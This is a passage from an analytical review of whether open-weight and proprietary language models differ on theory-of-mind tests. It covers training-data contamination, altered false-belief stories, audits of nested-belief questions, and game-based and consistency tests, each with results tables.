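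The number of models in the study would matter more than the number of questions. The story-test results make it plausible that well-matched models typically differ by about 6 points on a theory-of-mind test for reasons unrelated to openness. If so, the study would need about 12 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points, and about 32 pairs for a difference of 3 points. Several pairs from the same company would add less evidence, because models from one developer share data and methods.

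Comparing models from the same company removes differences between developers. OpenAI offers the closest match. GPT-5 nano (index 141.0), the smallest model in the GPT-5 series, came out two days after gpt-oss-120b (index 140.8). Researchers can run both with reasoning and choose the effort level. If one consistently did better on new stories, its developer, release date and general capability could not easily explain why.

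## Whether the models already knew the test stories

OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks for language models, as Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) note in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* One BIG-bench task, on knowledge and belief, includes the question of whether "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen" implies that Ann thinks so. A model trained on such questions may have an unfair advantage over one that wasn't. The argument's fifth premise therefore requires the stories to be new to both models.

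Exposure doesn't guarantee a high score, though. GPT-4 got only 43% of these questions right, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 63%. Either this task wasn't among the leaked ones, or exposure to it didn't help much.

### How test stories get into training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where many of the tests are freely available. Strachan and colleagues took all their main tests except the irony test from open databases and journal articles. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, along with exact copies. Filters that remove only exact matches can miss these. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which approximate copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean text from the same domain.

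The same leaked test material can help one model more than another. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted correct answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training text, repeating some 4 times and others up to 144 times. More repetitions had a larger effect, but the effect could fade as training continued. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a machine translation study in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination. If that also holds for theory-of-mind stories, GPT-4 could have gained more than Llama 2 from training on the same web page.

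A test can be in a model's training data only if it existed before the model was trained. The 2026 re-run of FANToM used conversations that had been public since 2023, so both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro may have trained on them.

### Test questions typed into ChatGPT

Researchers can also leak a test to a model's developer by running it on the model. In 2023, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but from March it no longer trained on requests sent through its programming interface. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that 90 had used the website. By its count, those papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including part of SocialIQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions that appears in several theory-of-mind studies.

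These figures are rough estimates of what OpenAI could have trained on, and they don't show whether it trained on that data. When a paper didn't report how many questions it used, Balloccu and colleagues usually assumed the whole dataset, which may make the total too high. Unpublished experiments would make it too low.

Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 by typing their stories into the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI may have received them. That probably didn't affect their own results, because OpenAI would have had to train the model again first, but it could affect tests of later OpenAI models. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends nothing to its developer, so this kind of leak mainly favours proprietary models. The advantage may not last long, since researchers often publish their stories and every developer can then collect them.

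Shapira and colleagues tested whether a leak had raised scores on SocialIQa, which has one public set of test questions and one that its creators keep secret. They drew 11 random samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference in accuracy for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They call this inconclusive. With samples of that size, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of less than about 5 points. It also can't detect any benefit from SocialIQa's public training questions, which would help with both sets.

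### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can study a proprietary model only through its output. One way to check whether it trained on a test item is to ask it to reproduce the item. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly reproduced the Sally-Anne story. A model that fails may still have trained on the item. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some proprietary models have filters that block text too similar to their training data, and that training on an item can improve a model's score even if the model can't recite it.

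Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can also run a check described by Sarıtaş and colleagues. The check adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to each successive token of a text and flags the text if the total is suspiciously high. A simple story made of common phrases will score high even if the model has never seen it, so researchers also need newly written stories in the same style for comparison. Even with open-weight models, *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* could not verify whether contamination had affected the public datasets it used.

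Researchers could search the training text of a fully open model, such as Pythia or OLMo, for each test story and for versions with different names and objects, and count the copies. Rivière and colleagues used saved versions of OLMo 2 to trace when its false-belief accuracy rose during training, and a search could show whether the rise came after the stories appeared in the training text. Nobody appears to have published such a search for theory-of-mind tests. It would be most useful for OLMo 2 13B, a top performer in Trott and colleagues' study, but it would not show whether the stories were in the training text of GPT-4 or Llama.

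### Ullman's altered stories

Researchers can't see most training data, so they have tested for memorisation indirectly by altering familiar stories to make the usual answer wrong. A model that has only memorised that answer should then fail.

Ullman altered two of Kosinski's stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one version, John puts a cat in a glass chest and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a transparent plastic box in the same room and leaves for work. John comes home and enters the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. Ullman's answer is that John thinks the cat is in the box, because he can see it through the plastic. GPT-3.5 gave "chest" a probability of 94% and "box" 0%.

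The table lists all eight alterations.

| Original story | What Ullman changed | GPT-3.5's probability for the usual, now wrong, answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate" | The bag is transparent | 95 |
| | Sam cannot read | 98 |
| | A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | 97 |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |
| Cat moved from basket to box | Both containers are transparent | 94 |
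| | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97 |
| | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97 |
| | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

Some of these failures depended on the wording. Asking where Mark would look, rather than where he thought the cat was, lowered the probability of the wrong answer from 99% to 54%. For the transparent bag, a prompt about what Sam loves eating made "popcorn" more likely than "chocolate". In an earlier version of the paper, an accidental extra space had reversed that result.

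Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A program that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261 probably hasn't learned to multiply. But many people would also get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper, so the argument is incomplete without evidence that people find the altered stories easy.

Shapira and colleagues built a larger set of 183 questions on 40 stories, including original, true-belief and altered versions, and gave it to several OpenAI models. On the moved-object stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% on the transparent-container version and 71.4% on the version with the object on the containers.

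Memorising the standard story could produce this pattern, but Shapira and colleagues also suggest other causes. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprising outcome. Training to be helpful may lead a model to give weight to every detail, including a label that the character can't read.

One reprinted ChatGPT answer looks like a memorised pattern. In the story, Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move.

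### Mistakes about what a character can see

Gandhi and colleagues, who created BigToM, attribute the transparency failures to errors about perception rather than belief. They think the model misjudges what the character can see, and the wrong belief follows from that. They report that adding a sentence saying the character can see through the object reduces the errors in GPT-4, but they give no scores.

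Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models go wrong (*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, 2024). They found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann also report in their review that spelling out such implications resolves many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

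This is good evidence that missing common-sense knowledge causes some of the failures. It doesn't rule out memorisation, because the added sentence also draws attention to the detail that makes the story unusual. Researchers could ask the model separately whether Sam can see the popcorn. If it answers yes but still answers that she believes the bag contains chocolate, its mistake is about belief. The explanation also doesn't cover the stories in which Sam can't read or wrote the label herself, since those don't depend on seeing through anything.

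### How people did on the altered stories

Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people as well as to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat 70B. They used three moved-object stories, about John's cat, Lucy's orange juice and Grace's biscuits, each in a standard version and four altered ones. About 50 people answered each of the 15 versions, and each person saw only one. Each model answered every version 15 times in separate chats.

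All three models did poorly when the containers were transparent, when the object was on them, and when someone had told the character about the move. People also failed the first two versions, usually answering that the character would look where they had left the object. Llama 2 consistently passed the question about the character who moved the object.

Their answer is understandable. Lucy can't find out that the juice has been moved until she comes back into the room, and a reader may imagine her going straight to where she left it. Few of these people are likely to have memorised the Sally-Anne test, so the same answer from a model is poor evidence that the model has memorised it.

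The version in which someone tells the character about the move is more informative, because people did much better on it than the models did. But GPT-4's results conflict. It failed this version here but scored 83.3% on the similar stories in Shapira and colleagues' set, where it chose from fixed answers after seeing a worked example. The stories include statements both that the character believed the message and that the character doesn't know what happened in the room. GPT-4 may have given more weight to the second statement in one study than in the other.

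### New stories with the same kind of answer

Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for each published test, keeping the logic of the originals but changing the content. A model that had memorised the published items should do worse on the new ones. They wrote none for the irony test because it did not come from a public source.

| Test | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
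| False belief | Near perfect on both | Near perfect on both | Near perfect on both | Near perfect on both |
| Faux pas | Better on new items | No clear difference | Worse on new items | No clear difference |
| Hinting | Better on new items | No clear difference | No clear difference | Better on new items |
| Strange stories | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

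The only drop in score from the original items to the new ones was GPT-3.5's on faux pas. Its score on the original items was already close to zero, so it can't have gained much from knowing them. Llama 2 scored higher on the new hinting items, whereas memorising the originals would have led to a lower score on the new ones. People also did better on the new hinting items, which suggests that these were easier.

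That difference in difficulty also makes memorisation harder to detect. If the new hinting items were easier, a model that had never seen either set should have scored higher on them, as people did. GPT-3.5 didn't, so having seen the originals could have given it a small advantage that the easier new items cancelled out. GPT-4 was already close to 100% and had little room to improve. Its Bayes factors, 0.91 for hinting and 0.77 for faux pas, are too close to 1 to settle the question.

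The new items are still good evidence that the models weren't repeating memorized answers to particular published stories. But they can't show whether a model had learned the stories' general pattern, because a model that always answers "where she left it" will pass new false-belief stories as easily as old ones.

### Newer models in 2026

Ullman warned that future models could train on the altered stories too, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* used new stories based on the same alterations. It tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. A model earned full marks if its answer and reasoning were both correct, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer when asked to explain. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores.

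| Model | Misleading labels, four alterations (%) | Moved object, transparent containers (%) | Moved object, "on" instead of "in" (%) | Moved object, character told of the move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok-3-mini | 88 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

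The models handled most of the alterations that had made GPT-3.5 fail. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the others, but each average comes from only two to eight questions, which is too few to rank the models.

The two alterations that still caused failures are the ones people had failed in the earlier study. The 2026 study had no human participants, so the models' scores of zero don't show that they do worse than people. The 2026 study's "on" story is also less clear than Ullman's, because it leaves out the sentence where the character looks around the room.

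The results for transparent objects support Gandhi and colleagues' explanation. Every model earned at least half marks on the story about a see-through shoe box, which includes the words "you can see what is inside". The moved-object story includes an aquarium and a transparent bag but doesn't state that anyone can see into them, and only GPT-5 earned any marks on it.

In the summary of its reasoning on the "on" story, Claude calls the story a "classic false belief task" and then gives the standard answer. This suggests that Claude recognised the type of test and overlooked the change, although such summaries don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The researchers instead think these two alterations are hard because they require picturing the scene.

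The study also reprints results on a paraphrased version of ToMi, which show how a learned pattern could distort a comparison. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its score on false-belief stories from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its score on true-belief stories from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving the average at 64.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.0% on false-belief stories and 59.5% on true-belief stories. At high effort, o3-mini would therefore lead DeepSeek-R1 by 22.5 points on a test with only false-belief stories and trail it by 31 points on a test with only true-belief stories.

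### What a drop on altered stories proves

If people find an altered story as easy as the original and a model does much worse on it, the model's original score overstated how well it tracks beliefs in general. The version in which someone tells the character about the move comes closest to meeting this condition. The drop doesn't prove that the model trained on the test, because the model could have learned from ordinary fiction that a character who leaves the room usually comes back mistaken, or misunderstood some other part of the story.

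To compare two models, we need to know whether altering the stories lowers one model's score more than the other's. Suppose model A scores 95% on the original stories and model B scores 80%. If both lose 30 points on the altered stories, A still leads by 15, and familiarity with the originals is unlikely to explain its lead. If A falls to 60% and B only to 75%, A's lead depended on something particular to the originals, which might be contamination. In Strachan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both near perfect on the standard false-belief stories and both failed the same three altered versions. These results give no sign that GPT-4 relied more on familiar stories than Llama 2 did.

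If a model's score doesn't drop on altered stories, that doesn't prove the standard ones were new to it, because it may have trained on both. Ullman's altered stories have been public since February 2023. A stronger test would use unpublished stories, both standard and altered, and include a human control group. The researchers would keep the stories private until they had tested every model, and would use proprietary models only through services whose owners don't train on requests.

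## Whether the questions require theory of mind

A story that no model has seen before is still a poor test of theory of mind if a reader can answer the question without thinking about anyone's beliefs. The argument's last premise is therefore about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Studies from 2024 to 2026 give reasons to doubt the construct validity of several tests used in the published comparisons. When researchers blocked shortcuts that let models answer without reasoning about beliefs, or had models use a belief instead of just stating it, scores usually fell and the models' ranking often changed.

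### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people about what someone believes from whether it reaches those answers by the same computation. For example, a program can answer multiplication problems correctly without multiplying, by looking up every product in a stored table.

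Someone who cares only about a model's answers can take its test score more or less at face value, provided the test covers enough kinds of situation. The score is indirect evidence of how the model computes those answers, because another method could have produced the same score. Hu and colleagues compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its own forehead instead of the reflection. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be a good one for animals.

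In their view, this explains much of the conflict in the literature. Most of the positive studies, such as Kosinski's, show that models match people's answers. Most of the negative ones, such as Ullman's, use altered stories to argue that models reach their answers differently from people, which can be true even when the answers match.

Hu and colleagues want future tests to target the computation. This is difficult partly because psychologists disagree about what computation humans use. On the classic account, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and they use it to infer the likely causes of an action. On other accounts, people imagine themselves in the other person's place or react directly to visible cues.

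A comparison between two models can avoid some of this dispute, because we can check whether a shortcut gives the right answer to a question without knowing how people reason. If it does, one model may score higher because it uses the shortcut more often. A model can also lose points for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as losing track of a long story. A story's wording can also mislead. If it mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may wonder why that detail is there and conclude that she has to rely on the label.

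### Questions with less nesting than their wording suggests

You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that most of the nested-belief questions they checked can be answered without tracking every layer of belief, even though such questions look like the hardest to answer by a shortcut. Consider the third-order question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" If all three watched the cake go into the cupboard together, a reader can answer correctly by ignoring beliefs and naming the cake's location.

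Now suppose that three things happen:

1. Amy, Ben and Carol watch the cake go on the table.
2. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben watch it go into the fridge.
3. Ben leaves, and Amy moves it to the cupboard.

Each layer of the question now depends on a different event.

| Layer of the question | Latest event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | 3 | Cupboard |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | 2 | Fridge |
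| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | 1 | Table |

You and colleagues define a question's effective order, r, as the number of different events in the middle column:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

Here k is the number of layers and sⱼ is the latest event that settles layer j. The effective order is 3 in this story and 1 in the story where everyone watched together. A high effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut. If Amy had moved the cake back to the table in the last step, the order would still be 3, but the right answer would be the cake's real location.

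They applied this measure to the most deeply nested questions in three of the story tests that Du and colleagues used to compare open-weight and proprietary models.

| Test | Questions checked | Layers in the wording | Average effective order | Questions that need every layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2 |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5 |

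Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions require all four layers of belief. In 85% of the 120, the right answer matches either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real final location. The most common reason a layer is unnecessary is that an extra character saw the same event as someone already in the question. In other cases, a character missed part of the story, but the object didn't move during that part.

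A question with a low effective order still has some value, because a careful reader has to think about who saw what to notice that nobody missed the last move. You et al. also accept that their measure doesn't show how a respondent reached an answer, so the audit doesn't prove that models took shortcuts on these tests. But it does mean that a high score on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions is little evidence of fourth-order reasoning.

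The audit also found inconsistencies in Hi-ToM's answer key. The published data contain each question twice, under two prompts, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions the key gives the two copies different answers. A model that answers both copies of one of these 55 questions the same way must get at least one wrong. If the 240 fourth-order questions in Gong and colleagues' study of reasoning were these copies, a model that always answered both copies the same way could score at most 77%.

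### Scores when every layer matters

You et al. then built their own test, HOPTOM, planning who would know what before writing each story. Its 100 stories are each written as a narrative and as a dialogue. Each version has five questions, from first to fifth order, whose answers depend on every layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models replied directly in their own words.

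| Order of the question | GPT-6 Sol (proprietary) | Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | Gemini 3 Flash (proprietary) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Second | 62.0 | 33.0 | 34.5 | 49.0 |
| Third | 58.5 | 42.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 |
| Fourth | 32.5 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Fifth | 36.0 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| All questions | 56.2 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 34.0 |

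The two proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude, differ by almost 20 points, while Claude and the open-weight DeepSeek differ by 2.5, which could easily be chance. On second-order questions, DeepSeek scored 16 points higher than Claude.

These models ran with extended thinking off. Turning it on raised the four models' average on fourth-order questions from 20.0% to 60.5%, so the scores without it are far below the best they can do. The 20 human participants got only 33.3% right, but they had three stories each and couldn't reread them while answering. They missed more than 40% of the first-order questions, so memory was probably a large part of their difficulty. Their score is therefore not a fair baseline for models that had the text available while answering.

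The gap between the models depends heavily on how they answer. The next table covers only the 500 questions on the narrative versions.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Seven options to choose from (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Program resolves the nesting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.2 | 89.2 | 59.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
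| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.2 | 33.2 | 43.2 | 77.0 |

In the last column, the model only reads the story and lists the events, noting who saw each one and who knew they had seen it. A short program then finds the latest event that determines each layer and returns the answer. GPT-6 Sol leads DeepSeek by 14.8 points with a chain of thought but by only 1.4 points with the program.

This suggests that DeepSeek records who knows what about as well as GPT-6 Sol does, but falls behind when it has to work through the layers. Another experiment, in which the models had to apply the program's rules themselves, supports this. GPT-6 Sol and Claude did almost as well as before, but DeepSeek fell to 29.2% and Gemini to 34.4% on a larger set that included easier control questions. Gemini is proprietary, so this weakness is not limited to open-weight models. Finding the right entry in a list several times in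 a row is not specific to reasoning about minds, so much of GPT-6 Sol's lead may come from a general skill at multi-step work.

Claude's 54-point gain from seeing the options is hard to explain. You et al. note that options can give clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but Claude did far better with options than with a chain of thought. GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing from the options. A multiple-choice version of HOPTOM would have put Claude first by more than 30 points.

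The researchers could also investigate how two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, reached their answers. On questions of second order or higher, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen 56% when a shortcut gave the correct answer, but both got only 10% right when no shortcut did. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question.

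They then hid one paragraph at a time from the part of the model producing the answer. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event typically made the answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When the model wrongly answered a shorter question, hiding the paragraph that settled that question usually had the largest effect. This is the kind of evidence about computation that Hu and colleagues ask for, and outsiders can't collect it for GPT-6 Sol.

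### Inferring a belief and applying it

A model may be able to say what someone knows but not use this when predicting what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Random guessing would score about 50% on each question. The table shows seven of the 21 models tested.

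| Model | Access | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Proprietary | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | Proprietary | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

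On awareness, these models score within 3 points of one another. On judgement, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-5 by almost 26 points and has the best score of all 21 models. On behaviour, it comes second to o1-preview. The other large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, does about as badly as Claude 3 Opus on judgement. The ranking changes from question to question, but not consistently in favour of open-weight or proprietary models.

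In one example of the failure, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o predicts that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, although the neighbour has no way of knowing it is there.

The judgement scores need more caution. A model that scored near 10% called the action unreasonable about nine times out of ten. Some models may have taken "reasonable" to mean sensible given all the facts, and by that standard buying mouldy crisps is unreasonable. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.6%, far above the 405B model, but that is close to chance, so it is not evidence of better understanding.

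In SimpleToM, as in the original faux pas test, the character is unaware in every story, so a model that always assumes ignorance gets a perfect score on the awareness questions. The test therefore can't fully establish that these models inferred the character's belief and then failed to use it.

The best defence of the models is that they can often apply the belief when reminded of it. When Gu and colleagues included a model's own answer to the awareness question in the next prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. Llama 3.1 405B reached 89.5% on behaviour, above GPT-4o's 82.8%, but only 25.8% on judgement. People usually don't need such a reminder, so the scores without it are still some evidence of how a model will respond in ordinary use.

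### Predicting another player and responding

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They want tests of "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to another agent. They show that language models can fail to act on their predictions about an opponent, whereas we assume that people who can make such predictions will act on them.

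Their opening experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure regret, which is how far a player's score falls short of the best possible score. Choosing at random adds about 1 point of regret per round.

Llama 2 70B Chat predicted its opponent's move correctly 92.1% of the time, but when asked to play, it lost 0.86 points per round compared with the best play, a measure called regret. Playing the winning move against its own predictions would have cut that loss to 0.12. Models with similar prediction scores can also differ widely in how well they play. Mixtral, another open-weight model, and the Llama 2 70B base model both predicted with close to 97% accuracy, but Mixtral's regret was 0.54, compared with 0.97 for the base model.

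This experiment tested only open-weight models, so it can't show whether a ranking against proprietary models would change. The models were also early ones, and the prompts for predicting and playing were separate, with no reminder to connect the two.

A stronger objection is that beating an opponent who always plays rock doesn't require theory of mind. The researchers' own comparison program did it almost perfectly by learning from past moves. Passing this test therefore wouldn't show that a model attributes beliefs to anyone, although failing it does show that the model doesn't act on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues wouldn't see this as a defect, because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves and don't require an explicit model of another mind. Their definition is closer to the behavioural view than to the computational one.

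Planning to change someone's beliefs is a harder test of whether a model can use theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models moved objects and sent characters in and out of rooms to make those characters believe particular things. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. On tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well at planning as at answering questions about equivalent stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at planning, where its odds of success were about an eighth of its odds on the questions. All six models were proprietary, so the gap between two proprietary models on a question-and-answer test can also be misleading.

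### Whether the answers fit together

If a model's answers come from a single understanding of how people think, they should also agree with one another across situations. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a theory of mind as a theory in the ordinary sense. It should apply in any setting and let a model both predict actions from beliefs and desires and infer beliefs and desires from actions. They don't require it to match the human one.

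Researchers tested GPT-4o on a situation simple enough to try every combination of conditions. Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what he believes is in each container and which fruits he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which one he will open. He should choose the nearby box unless he thinks it holds only a fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions best matched a set of rules based on beliefs, desires and effort.

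The researchers then replaced the fruit with films. The character can go to a screening that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each film is action, romance or both. Every fruit case has an exact film counterpart, so a model using the same principles should give nearly the same probabilities in both settings. The correlation between GPT-4o's action predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

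In the last test, GPT-4o had to predict an action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred from that same action. It did so too unreliably to be using one consistent theory.

The two settings may not be equivalent in practice. Walking 50 steps takes little effort, while waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a bigger inconvenience, and a sensible observer might weigh them differently. The study compared GPT-4o with rules instead of with people who had answered both versions, so we don't know how strongly people's answers to the two would correlate. These doubts apply less to the last test, which checks GPT-4o's answers against each other within one setting.

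Muchovej and colleagues tested only one snapshot of GPT-4o, from May 2024. They expect other models to perform similarly, but their results can't show whether the ranking would change. For example, GPT-4o could fail all these consistency tests and still be more consistent than Llama.

### Choosing the same word

Games make it harder to succeed by recognising a familiar story. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, use a game about Schelling points, which are choices that people can converge on without communicating because they stand out. Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon, and each must pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

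- If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "stitches", which relates to both jobs.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, both should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. The proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew, most of the other models made that choice in about 20–30% of games. When neither knew, most models failed almost completely unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that hint.

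The best proprietary model clearly leads here, but the comparison is badly matched because the 12 open-weight models had at most 31 billion parameters and none was among the strongest available. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, was the only model besides Gemini 3.1 Pro whose reasoning in successful games consistently fitted what the players knew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. It may have agreed with the expected answers because it had chosen the words. Two copies of the same model can also give matching answers because they share a tendency, without reasoning about each other. No people played the game, so it's unclear whether people would find "bicycle" the obvious choice. Rocca and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and plan to test people and mixed pairs of models.

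### Outguessing an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games from economics. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. Some models also played with a prompt that told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. People earned about 27 points per round.

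| Model | Access | Ordinary prompt (points) | With prediction first (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 26.6 | Not tested |

DeepSeek scored higher than Gemini with either prompt. It matched GPT-4.1 under the ordinary prompt but scored lower when both models were prompted to predict first. DeepSeek with the prediction prompt scored well above GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt. Which side appears to be ahead therefore depends on the prompt and on which proprietary model is compared.

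The gains don't show that the models had begun to understand the employer. With the prediction prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse, yet all three earned much more than under the ordinary prompt. DeepSeek had shirked almost every time under that prompt and changed its choice in only 0.4% of rounds, which made it easy for an adaptive opponent to exploit. Much of its gain may have come from becoming less predictable.

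GPT-5 did clearly better than both DeepSeek and people at rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. It was also the only player that did better as the programs became more sophisticated. But GPT-5 reasons before answering, whereas the DeepSeek model answered directly, so GPT-5's lead may come from the reasoning setting.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the players' choices. In the inspection game, the model that best fit the choices of both GPT-5 and people was one in which a player considers how their own moves influence the opponent. The fitted model reproduced how often people switched between working and shirking, but not how often GPT-5 did. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) makes the more general objection that a model can fit someone's choices well without describing the computation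 that produced them.

Their own study had models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs about the other player were known exactly at every step. This let them score a model's winnings separately from its reports of what the opponent believed. After training on examples of good moves, the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, playing as the seeker against one of the more sophisticated opponents, went from losing 13.5 points per match to winning 2.3. In a separate test, a similarly trained version's reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50% would have been.

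The proprietary GPT-5.4 had the same difficulty with belief reports. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best available move 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%, although there were only 54 decisions per condition. GPT-5.4 could use a belief but had trouble inferring it, the reverse of what the SimpleToM results suggest about most models. In SimpleToM, it is obvious that Mary can't see inside a can of crisps, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponent's beliefs have to be worked out from a long series of moves.
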